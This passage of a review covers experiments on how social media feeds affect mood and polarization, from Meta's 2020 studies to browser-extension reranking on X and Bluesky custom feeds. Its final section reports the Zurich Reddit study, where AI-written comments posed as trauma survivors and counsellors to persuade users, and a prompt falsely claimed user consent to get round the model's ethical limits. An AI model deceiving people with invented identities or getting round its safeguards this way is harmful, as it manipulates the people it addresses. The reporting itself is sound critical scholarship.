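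NORC's institutional review board approved the experiments before they began. Meta was paying NORC for the surveys, so the board was not wholly separate from the sponsor, but it did examine the plans, which no board had done for the emotion experiment. University boards handled the academics' part of the work, and a consulting firm, Ethical Resolve, advised on ethics. Not everyone whose data the project used had individually consented. Nyhan and colleagues also analyzed aggregate data on what all active adult users in the United States saw, when 231 million people there opened Facebook every month.

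Asking for consent made the sample smaller and less typical. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited to the deactivation study completed it, and those who joined were more liberal and more politically active than other users. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups, but this cannot correct for differences they did not measure. The sample was also too small to reliably detect very small effects. The Facebook estimate has a standard error of 0.015 SD, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.042 SD. The study would probably have missed an effect of 0.02 SD, about the size of the largest in the 2012 experiment.

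### Six weeks off against one week off

Meta invited 10.6 million adult Facebook users and 2.6 million adult Instagram users in the United States. People could join if they were willing to leave the platform for $25 a week. The main samples had 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram who had been using the platform for at least 15 minutes a day.

A random 27% of each sample could earn $150 by staying away for six weeks, until just after the election. The rest, the control group, could earn $25 by staying away for one week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Because everyone left for at least a week, both groups believed they were in a study about leaving. This reduces the risk that people report feeling better because they think the researchers expect it. If everyone in the main samples had stayed away for the agreed time, the payments just for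 staying away would have totaled about $2.1 million.

Meta switched off the accounts on 23 September 2020 and could see who came back. During the five weeks when only the six-week group was meant to stay off, 15% to 20% of that group used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% of the control group. Allcott and colleagues scaled up the difference in outcomes between the groups to estimate the effect of staying off completely.

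After the election, NORC asked people how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The five answers ran from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers reversed the scores for depression and anxiety so that a higher number always meant feeling better. They then put the three scores on a common scale and averaged them into one index.

People who left Facebook scored 0.060 SD higher on this index than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.09. People who left Instagram scored 0.041 SD higher, with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.07. With 61 outcomes and a 5% significance threshold, about three would pass by chance on average even if leaving affected none of them. After the preregistered correction for this, the Facebook result still passed easily, but the Instagram result no longer passed.

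On both platforms, happiness improved most and anxiety least, and neither change in anxiety was statistically significant. The Facebook effect would move a person at the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The average change across both platforms and all three questions is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Allcott and colleagues cite a review of 419 trials in which psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improved well-being by 0.27 SD on average. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%.

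Seven earlier experiments, all much smaller, had found an average improvement of 0.11 SD. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of people who left Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election, found an average of 0.05 SD across its own set of experiments. There is therefore fairly good evidence that leaving Facebook makes people feel slightly better. Comparing heavy users with light users, as hundreds of studies have done, is a poor substitute for an experiment. When Allcott and colleagues made this comparison among their own Instagram participants, they found either no relationship or a slightly positive one between use and mood.

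Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* that leaving Facebook or Instagram had little or no effect on the same participants' political views, dislike of the opposing party or beliefs about election fraud.

### Results by age and sex

The average conceals some possible differences between groups. In the table, a positive number means that people felt better after leaving.

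| Platform | Group | Effect on the mood index (SD) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Women 18–34 | 0.024 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
| Facebook | Women 35 and over | 0.077 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Facebook | Men 18–34 | 0.051 | −0.02 to 0.12 |
| Facebook | Men 35 and over | 0.095 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Instagram | Women 18–24 | 0.111 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Instagram | Women 25 and over | 0.040 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
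| Instagram | Men 18–24 | 0.019 | −0.06 to 0.10 |
| Instagram | Men 25 and over | −0.001 | −0.07 to 0.06 |

Allcott and colleagues say that people over 35 drive the Facebook effect and women under 25 drive the Instagram effect. They call the analysis exploratory because they had not preregistered the split by age and sex together. The intervals overlap a good deal, and a test for differences among the four Instagram groups gives a P value of 0.062, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The result for young women matches a worry many people had before the study, which makes it more believable than a pattern found by trawling through the data, but it still needs to be replicated.

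The Instagram estimate also depends on who is counted. When the researchers included people who used Instagram for less than 15 minutes a day, the average effect rose from 0.041 to 0.069 SD, although they had expected leaving to have little effect on such light users. The study had no participants under 18, so it can't settle the argument about teenagers.

### What the deactivation study leaves out

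Each participant left while nearly all their friends stayed. If a whole school or town left together, people might feel even better, because nobody would be missing out and friends would find other ways to meet. Or they might feel worse, because they would lose an easy way to keep in touch. The closest evidence Allcott and colleagues cite is a study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when many students at a college gained access at about the same time. It found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD, an effect about 40% larger than the one Allcott and colleagues found. But that study covered only students, and Facebook did not yet have a news feed.

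If distress in a population fell by 0.06 SD, about 740,000 fewer people in every 100 million would be above a threshold set 1.5 SD above the mean. Applying that figure to Facebook requires assuming that everybody leaving at once would have the same effect on each person as leaving alone.

Among participants with tracking software on their phones, leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, about three-quarters of which went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. The Instagram result therefore mostly compares using Instagram with other screen activities, such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, rather than with time away from a screen.

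The sample excluded people who wanted more than $25 a week to leave, who may be those who enjoy the platform most or find it hardest to stop. Some effects may take longer than five weeks to appear, and others may fade within that time. The weeks before an election were also unusual, and the control group's mood dipped by 0.07 to 0.09 SD around the vote. But the effect of leaving was no larger among people who followed more political pages, which gives some reason to think it was not just relief from campaign news. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) applies a similar design to AI assistants.

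Leaving a platform removes everything at once, including friends' news, advertisements, arguments and notifications, so the result cannot show whether a different order of posts would have made people feel better. This is its main limitation for decisions about ranking.

### Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one

Another experiment in the project changed the order of posts. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranked feed.

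People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Three months of this produced no significant change in affective polarization, in how far apart people were on political issues, in political knowledge or in other main attitudes. Guess discussed these null results in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

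None of those attitudes is a mood, not even affective polarization. The team does not appear to have published any estimate of how the chronological feed affected happiness, sadness or anger. The eight main attitudes in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, which also did not change measurably, are not moods either, although the stopping rule shows that the researchers were monitoring some measures of welfare. These studies therefore do not establish how ranking affects mood, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that ranking is harmless. The drop in time spent is too ambiguous to show how users felt.

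Even on politics, a null result from these months is limited evidence. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project, said in Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that researchers are probably least likely to find a fall in polarization during an election campaign.

### The emergency changes of late 2020

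Meta changed the ranked feed that served as the control while the chronological-feed experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using a separate Meta dataset on news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. So the ranked feed may have looked better next to the chronological one than it would have in an ordinary month.

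By a rough estimate, if the emergency measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed would still have had about 22% less of it than the chronological feed, rather than 41% less. If the measures applied only from 3 November, for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the figure is about 32%. Both estimates assume that the measures did not affect the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues are cautious about the 24% figure because they measured untrustworthiness differently and false stories may have surged after the vote.

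The objection also applies to the null results on attitudes. If the ordinary ranked feed is more polarizing than a chronological one, temporarily cleaning it up would have narrowed the difference and made it harder to detect.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. They also answered the criticism in a letter that *Science* published alongside it, according to Courthouse News. Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced its changes publicly, but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The problem is less likely to affect the deactivation study, because participants got their accounts back on 4 November, a day after the shift that Bagchi and colleagues found. However, Meta has never published the timing of most of the 63 measures.

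Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms do not have to declare changes to their algorithms, even though researchers have to preregister their plans. A company that knows it is being studied could therefore improve its feed while the study runs. They give no evidence that Meta changed its feed to influence this study, and the company had another obvious reason to act after a disputed election. A public log of major ranking changes would let outsiders check whether a platform had changed its feed during a study.

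### "Independence by permission"

Wagner, the collaboration's official observer, spent more than 500 hours in meetings and interviewed 41 people. He concluded in *Science* in 2023 that the studies were rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because the researchers had "independence by permission from Meta".

Wagner gave Hendrix several examples. The academics could compare existing feeds, such as a ranked one and a chronological one, but Meta would not let them invent new ones. For research on mood, that rules out one of the most useful experiments, testing a feed designed to leave people feeling better. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but would probably not volunteer anything more. In one case, academics asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood that they couldn't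 have it. After a journal had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said they could have had some network data. Wagner could not tell whether the cause was reluctance or a misunderstanding.

Meta also helped decide which papers came first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on the platform, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. There was also an innocent reason for this order, since experiments were quicker to analyze. Still, the first headlines were largely about null results. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to evidence that key features of its platforms do not alone cause harmful polarization. *Science* objected to that reading, and Wagner agreed with the journal. The result on mood, which is slightly unfavorable to Meta, came out almost two years later. Allcott and colleagues say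 they had planned one paper on all the outcomes and split it when it became too long.

Meta replied in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had full operational and intellectual independence. Several of them, and Wagner, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the company had supplied virtually all the data they asked for and had not tried to influence the work. This is good evidence that the researchers reported their estimates honestly, but weaker evidence that they asked for everything that mattered, since they could only request data they knew about.

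The most practical weakness of this arrangement is that Meta can decline to repeat it. People involved in the project also advised against repeating it, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023). Lazer, one of the 17 academics on the project, wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg's Immoderate Proposal* that when Meta later changed how it handles misinformation, it invited no independent research on the effects. Researchers who want to test a feed without the platform's permission have to alter it on the user's own device, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X.

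## Reordering the feeds of volunteers on X, Facebook and Reddit

Researchers can alter a feed on the user's own device by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. The platform sends its posts as usual, and the extension rearranges them before they reach the screen. Two large experiments used this method during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Unlike the published Meta studies of ranking, both asked people, while they were using the altered feed, how they felt.

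### How a browser extension reorders a feed

Piccardi and colleagues' extension worked on X's "For You" tab, the feed that X's algorithm selects. Each time a participant loaded the feed, X's server sent about 35 posts. The extension intercepted them and passed them to the researchers' server, where a small language model picked out the political posts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a larger model, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, such as whether it expressed dislike of opposing partisans, support for political violence or distrust of people in general. The researchers counted a post as hostile if at least four answers were yes. Their server then reordered the batch and returned it to the browser. The whole process added about three seconds when the feed first opened. The control group's posts took the same route but came back in their original order, so both groups had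 the same delay.

The researchers moved each hostile post down the feed by a distance that grew with its score, but people who scrolled far enough still reached it. Adding hostile posts was harder because a browser receives only the posts that X has chosen for that user. The researchers therefore used posts that X had recommended in the past day to other participants with the same political leaning. They picked one at random from the 100 most hostile and inserted it at a random place in the feed. The added hostility came mostly from the participant's own political side.

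The method works only for people who read X in a browser on a computer. Martin Saveski, one of the researchers, told Makin of *Scientific American* that phone apps would be "technically more difficult", though the team was looking into them.

### Ten days of more or less hostility on X

The team recruited American adults from two online survey panels in July and August 2024 and paid them $20 each. All were Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. The extension changed nothing for three days, then altered the feeds of the treated groups for seven. One experiment, with 727 people, reduced exposure to hostile political posts by 91% compared with its control group. A parallel one, with 529 people, increased exposure by 23%. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reported the results in *Science*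 in November 2025.

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts (95% interval) | More hostile posts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
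| Warmth towards the other party, asked the day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Calm and excitement did not change measurably in either experiment. The slider for emotions had labels at 25 ("a little") and 50 ("moderately"), so a five-point change in anger is a fifth of the distance between them. If people's answers had a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, that change would be 0.2 SD, ten times the largest change in emotion words in Facebook's 2012 experiment. The change in warmth the day after equals about three years of the long-run rise in American affective polarization.

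The placement of the questions affects how to interpret the anger result. In the experiment that added hostile posts, the question appeared in the next available place after the added post. In the experiment that moved hostile posts down the feed, the control group saw the question just after a hostile post, while the treated group saw it at the same point in the feed, after the hostile post had been moved. So the five-point difference is mostly between how people feel just after reading a hostile post and how they feel after reading something else. Their average anger over a whole session may have changed much less. This would also help explain why adding about 11 hostile posts a day affected anger as much as moving about 85 a day down the feed.

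The next day's questionnaire found no significant change in emotions. It asked only about feelings "while reading social media like Twitter/X last week", so work and family should have influenced the answers less than if it had asked about life in general. The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts make people angrier and sadder for a moment, but it provides no evidence that a week of them changes anyone's mood.

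### Five alternative rankings over six months

The second experiment was larger and much longer. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to propose rankings that might reduce hostility between political groups. Judges chose three entries, and the organizers added two more. A Chrome extension applied the five rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. The sample was 9,386 American adults, of whom 2,729 kept the ordinary rankings as a control group. Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund the experiment and made the software that scored posts for two of the rankings.

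Volunteers answered surveys on several outcomes before the election and before the inauguration in January 2025. The polarization index combined warmth towards each party with comfort at having friends in it. For the experience index, people reported whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful there, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they thought was bad for the world. The well-being index, which is close to a measure of mood, was based on how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives.

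| What the ranking did | Polarization (SD) | Experiences (SD) | Well-being (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
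| Added posts from 95 credible news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

An asterisk marks a P value below 0.05. A negative number means less polarization in the first column of results, but worse experiences or lower well-being in the other two.

The fall in polarization is small and statistically weak. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, which on its own falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. About half of the overall change came from people cooling towards their own side. The team preregistered ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a P value below 0.005. Going by the published standard errors, the worsening of experiences would meet that threshold, with a P value of about 0.002, but the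 fall in polarization would not, at about 0.02.

Stray and colleagues do not know why two of the rankings made people's experiences worse. They suggest that news is often upsetting, that people dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have pushed out ones users valued. Adding news reduced polarization the most but also worsened people's experiences the most, so a ranking that makes people less hostile to the other party may not make them feel better.

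Compared with the control group, volunteers with reordered feeds spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Because they used these sites so little on their computers, the changes amount to roughly 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. A manager at X who judged these rankings only by time spent would have counted most of them as improvements.

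### Why the short and long experiments may disagree

The two experiments seem to contradict each other on feelings. The shorter one found clear changes in anger and sadness, while the longer one found no change in well-being. The extension that Stray and colleagues used also put one of five questions in people's feeds each week, and one asked whether reading the platform that day made them "angry, sad, or disgusted". The answers showed no effect either.

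That second null result is weak evidence. People answered the question only 2,297 times, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.28. If this is in points on the question's five-point scale, as seems likely, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.8 points or larger. The change in anger on X would be about 0.2 points on such a scale. The question also didn't appear directly after a hostile post, when any effect should be strongest.

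The null result for well-being is more informative, with an estimate of −0.003 SD and a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.03. The average effect of these rankings on well-being was therefore probably smaller, in either direction, than the 0.06 SD improvement in mood from leaving Facebook for five extra weeks. The study could still have missed an effect of 0.02 SD.

Participants in the longer experiment also spent much less time on the altered feeds. People in the experiment on X had the feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day, although half of them spent less than 20. Those in the longer experiment averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit, and anything they read on their phones kept its usual order. Most of the five rankings also promoted constructive posts, and only one specifically moved insults and outrage down.

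Dropout was heavy, though it probably does not explain the difference. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Those who left in the first week cannot have been reacting to the new rankings, because the extension left everyone's feed in its original order for at least the first two weeks. Later, treated people and controls answered the surveys at almost the same rate, but this does not prove that the same sorts of people left each group. If the new feeds drove away people they upset, and ordinary irritation drove away a similar number of controls, the treated people who remained would look more content than the treated group as a whole.

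Time may matter too. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a ranking change, and the final survey came three to four months after the rankings began. Both experiments can be right, since a hostile post can make someone angry for a few minutes even if months of a slightly kinder feed on a computer don't noticeably change how cheerful or rested they feel.

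### What X's own ranking promotes

These experiments tested rankings that researchers had designed. Whether X's ordinary ranking makes people angrier depends partly on how much hostile material it promotes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose with those a chronological feed would have shown. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Stray and colleagues add that users in this audit reported anger or sadness when they saw the political posts the ranking recommended.

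One possible defence of the ranking is that people like emotional posts but have no setting for requesting them. Milli and colleagues say in the paper's 2023 preprint that a high share of emotional posts is not enough to tell what people would deliberately choose from what they react to automatically. An audit therefore needs to ask users what they think of the posts as well as count their clicks.

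For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) scored the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X. The ranking was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, according to the team's summary in Fast Company Middle East. Stanford University (2026) explains that users engage more with posts they disagree with, which the ranking then treats as a sign of interest. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have a disproportionate influence, according to a 404 Media report reposted in Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. So a user who argues with an infuriating post may receive more like it. The published summaries give no measurement of mood, so they provide evidence about what the feed contains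 and why, but only suggest how it leaves people feeling.

The most direct test of X's ranking is reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. They needed no extension because X lets users choose their feed. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD, but did not change affective polarization. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

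Neither switch significantly affected life satisfaction. Dissatisfaction rose by 0.03 SD when the algorithm was turned on, but the P value of 0.34 implies a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.10. That range includes a harm as large as the benefit of leaving Facebook. The study does not report anger or sadness, which change faster than life satisfaction.

The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off seems to come partly from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. This could help explain the null results on Meta's platforms, where researchers had only switched the algorithm off. It also means that users' feeds may remain changed after a test ends and the old ranking is restored.

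### Agreeing to a change without knowing its direction

The researchers in all of these experiments asked participants for consent, but some told them more than others. Participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment knew which feed they had because they had to select it themselves. Stray and colleagues told people that they would "make small changes to which content you see on social media" and that they were trying to make a better user experience, but not which changes each person would get. Piccardi and colleagues gave "only essential information about the study's purpose", so that participants would not guess what the researchers hoped to find and answer accordingly.

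This is a much smaller omission than Facebook's in 2012. The volunteers knew they were in a study, had installed the software themselves, and could remove it. But they lacked a fact that some would have wanted, especially in the group that received extra hostile posts. The researchers expected those posts to make people colder towards the other party, and measured whether they also made people angrier and sadder. A university review board approved this.

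The researchers defend the decision by arguing that the study added no extra risk, because the added posts were already on X and X constantly reorders people's feeds. That conclusion is too strong, because their own results show that the extra posts made people angrier. A board could reasonably accept a better defence, which is that the harm was small and brief. The participants were adults who already had political posts in their feeds, each saw about 11 extra hostile posts a day for a week, and anyone could stop without penalty.

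A board could also have asked whether the study needed the group that saw more hostile posts. Seeing fewer had a nearly equal and opposite effect, so the gentler experiment alone would have established most of the result. Nyhan and colleagues had made the gentler choice on Facebook. But the group with extra posts shows more directly what happens when a platform promotes hostility, which is what critics accuse platforms of doing. If a board accepts that reason, it can still ask for a stopping rule like the one Nyhan and colleagues had, and for an explanation to participants when the study ends. The ethics statement from Piccardi and colleagues lists approval, consent, payment and the right to withdraw, but neither of these safeguards.

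*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network. The researchers told participants at the start that their feeds might or might not seem different. They promised to give full details at the end and to let people keep the new feed if they liked it. This approach withholds information only for as long as the study needs.

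Another approach is to let users choose how to reorder their own feeds. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave people controls for how much a feed should favour values such as caring, achievement or novelty. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the resulting feed from X's usual one, though this became harder as they adjusted more values at once. Such controls give people a real say over their feeds, but they are a poor way to measure effects on mood, because people who have just chosen a kinder feed may expect to feel better.

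### Whether consent spoils the experiment

The experiment on X is good evidence that it is manageable if people behave differently because they know they are in an experiment, which is a common argument against asking for consent. Afterwards, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, and the share was almost the same in the treated and control groups. The researchers also trained software to predict from participants' written comments whether their feeds had been altered, and it did no better than chance. Knowing about the study might still have made people in both groups pay more attention to their feelings.

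This works best for changes that people can't easily see, such as Facebook's 2012 filter. Removing all news, for example, would be harder to disguise.

The bigger problem with consent is its effect on the size and make-up of the sample. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people to get a final sample of 9,386 and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, or about $43 per participant. At that rate, recruiting the roughly 78,000 people needed to detect an effect of 0.02 SD would cost about $3.3 million, before allowing for dropouts. Even a team with that much money might not find enough people, since Stray and colleagues found that they had nearly exhausted the American market-research industry for a few weeks. A platform can invite its own users at almost no cost, so recruitment is more of a problem for outsiders than for the companies that usually object to consent.

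Volunteers also differ from other users. In both experiments, they were adults who used social media on computers and were willing to let researchers record what they saw. More than 60% in each were Democrats. Neither experiment can show how a ranking affects teenagers, people who use social media only on their phones, or people too distressed to take part in a survey. If a small group of vulnerable users suffers most of the harm, a sample that misses them will make a ranking look safer than it is.

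An experiment on a few thousand scattered volunteers also cannot show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Friends would also see calmer posts and might write more calmly themselves, and people who make a living from attention would have less reason to provoke. Stray and colleagues expect these reactions to increase the benefits. That is plausible for hostility between political parties, but they have not tested it, and it may not hold for mood.

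### Independent tests on open platforms

An extension can only rearrange the posts a platform sends, unless researchers find another source, as both teams did. Bluesky doesn't have this limit. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that on open networks like this one, outsiders can replace parts of the service, including the ranking, without negotiating with the company. According to *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026), about 18,000 people and organizations have published roughly 40,000 custom feeds on Bluesky.

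Brady and colleagues used a custom feed of this kind on Bluesky around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned about 2,000 American partisans to a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological one, or a new one that gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reports that ranking by engagement amplified toxic and morally charged political posts, and that the new ranking reduced this amplification without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers asked in surveys whether people enjoyed Bluesky and what they thought of the other party, but not how angry, sad or calm they felt. The same design could easily include those questions.

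Bluesky is far smaller than Facebook or X, and its users have chosen an unusual network, so results from it may not apply elsewhere. It also lets anyone publish a custom feed, which extends the gap in research rules beyond companies. A hobbyist or a political campaign could vary a feed at random and watch what subscribers do, without any review.

Reddit does not let outsiders replace its ranking, but researchers can still test invented posts there without exposing the public to them. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser-based system that inserts invented posts into a volunteer's view of the site. A test with 219 people found no significant difference in how they perceived the invented posts and the real ones. The software also keeps any votes or comments on the invented posts from reaching Reddit.

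## The University of Zurich's undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted well over a thousand AI-written comments on a public Reddit forum, and people who replied thought they were arguing with other members. The team measured whether AI could change people's opinions and did not measure their mood. The case matters for mood experiments because an ethics committee reviewed the plan beforehand, whereas nobody outside Facebook reviewed the company's 2012 mood experiment in advance. The committee identified the main problems, but the researchers went ahead without fixing them.

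### The committee's advice

The Reddit experiment began as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate. The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project in April 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went against this advice by posting undisclosed AI comments on r/changemyview, a forum that bans them.

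The researchers were free to ignore the ethics committee's advice. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reported that the committee's recommendations are not legally binding and that it cannot reject a study that falls short of its standards. The researchers nevertheless told the forum's moderators that the university's review board had approved the study, and gave an approval number. They also said the committee had acknowledged that getting prior consent was impractical. Both accounts could be true, since the committee might have accepted this and still wanted people to know as much as possible.

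The moderators' public statement, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), says the committee had authorized "values based arguments", but the researchers switched to arguments tailored to each person without consulting it again. The researchers had cited a provision that lets researchers submit a group of studies to the committee together before settling the details of each. According to the university's account in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the lead researcher left the university in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards.

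### How the AI accounts worked

People on r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. The forum had about 3.8 million members.

The researchers' software randomly assigned each suitable new post to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, a language model was given only the post. For a personalized reply, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. For a "community aligned" reply, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software wrote 16 candidate replies for each post, a model picked one in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes.

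The instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. 404 Media printed the text in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *do not worry about ethical implications* that the researchers included this statement to get around the model's built-in ethical limits.

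The team started with 34 accounts. The researchers told users, in comments quoted in Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, that Reddit hid the comments of 21 accounts within two weeks and that the other 13 kept posting. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments.

Many of the comments included an invented life story. One account claimed to be a victim of statutory rape at 15. Others claimed to be a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, or a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators later released with Reddit's permission, and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience.

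The researchers said that a team member had checked every comment for harm. Their analysis plan, which Munger quotes, allowed this check to happen either before a comment appeared or shortly after. The AI's false claim to be a rape survivor evidently passed the check.

### What the draft found

The researchers circulated a short anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which compared the AI comments with those of human members.

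| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people comes from these figures. They also show that profiling the posters, one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, made no detectable difference to persuasiveness.

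The human figure covers only direct replies to the original post. A reply counted as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, which is fairly generous to the humans. But the researchers left out of the AI figures every post that someone later deleted, which was 583 (55%) of the 1,061 posts the AI accounts had commented on. Munger points out that the deletions came after the AI's replies and may be related to how persuasive those replies were, and says this could explain the entire effect.

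Deletion could account for a large part of the AI's reported advantage, but not all of it. If the three groups were about equal in size, the draft's percentages imply roughly 70 successes among the 478 posts that remained. Even if the AI had failed on every deleted post, its success rate would be about 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate.

Other differences between the AI and human comments are harder to remove. The typical AI comment was 226 words long and had been selected over 15 alternatives, while the human average includes hastily written one-sentence comments. The AI could also invent whatever personal experience suited the argument. The comparison therefore does not show whether AI argues better than a person who makes the same effort and is equally willing to lie. A delta is also a public gesture, made on the spot in a debating forum, and nobody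 asked the posters a week later what they believed. The draft was never peer reviewed and the researchers withdrew it, so it is weak evidence for any claim about how persuasive AI is.

The researchers did not measure the experiment's effect on people's feelings, including whether a false story of abuse distressed those who replied to it or how members felt when they learned that AI had written the comments. The university later called the risks, including trauma, "minimal", but the experiment had collected no data that could confirm this.

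### Disclosure, apology and the end of the paper

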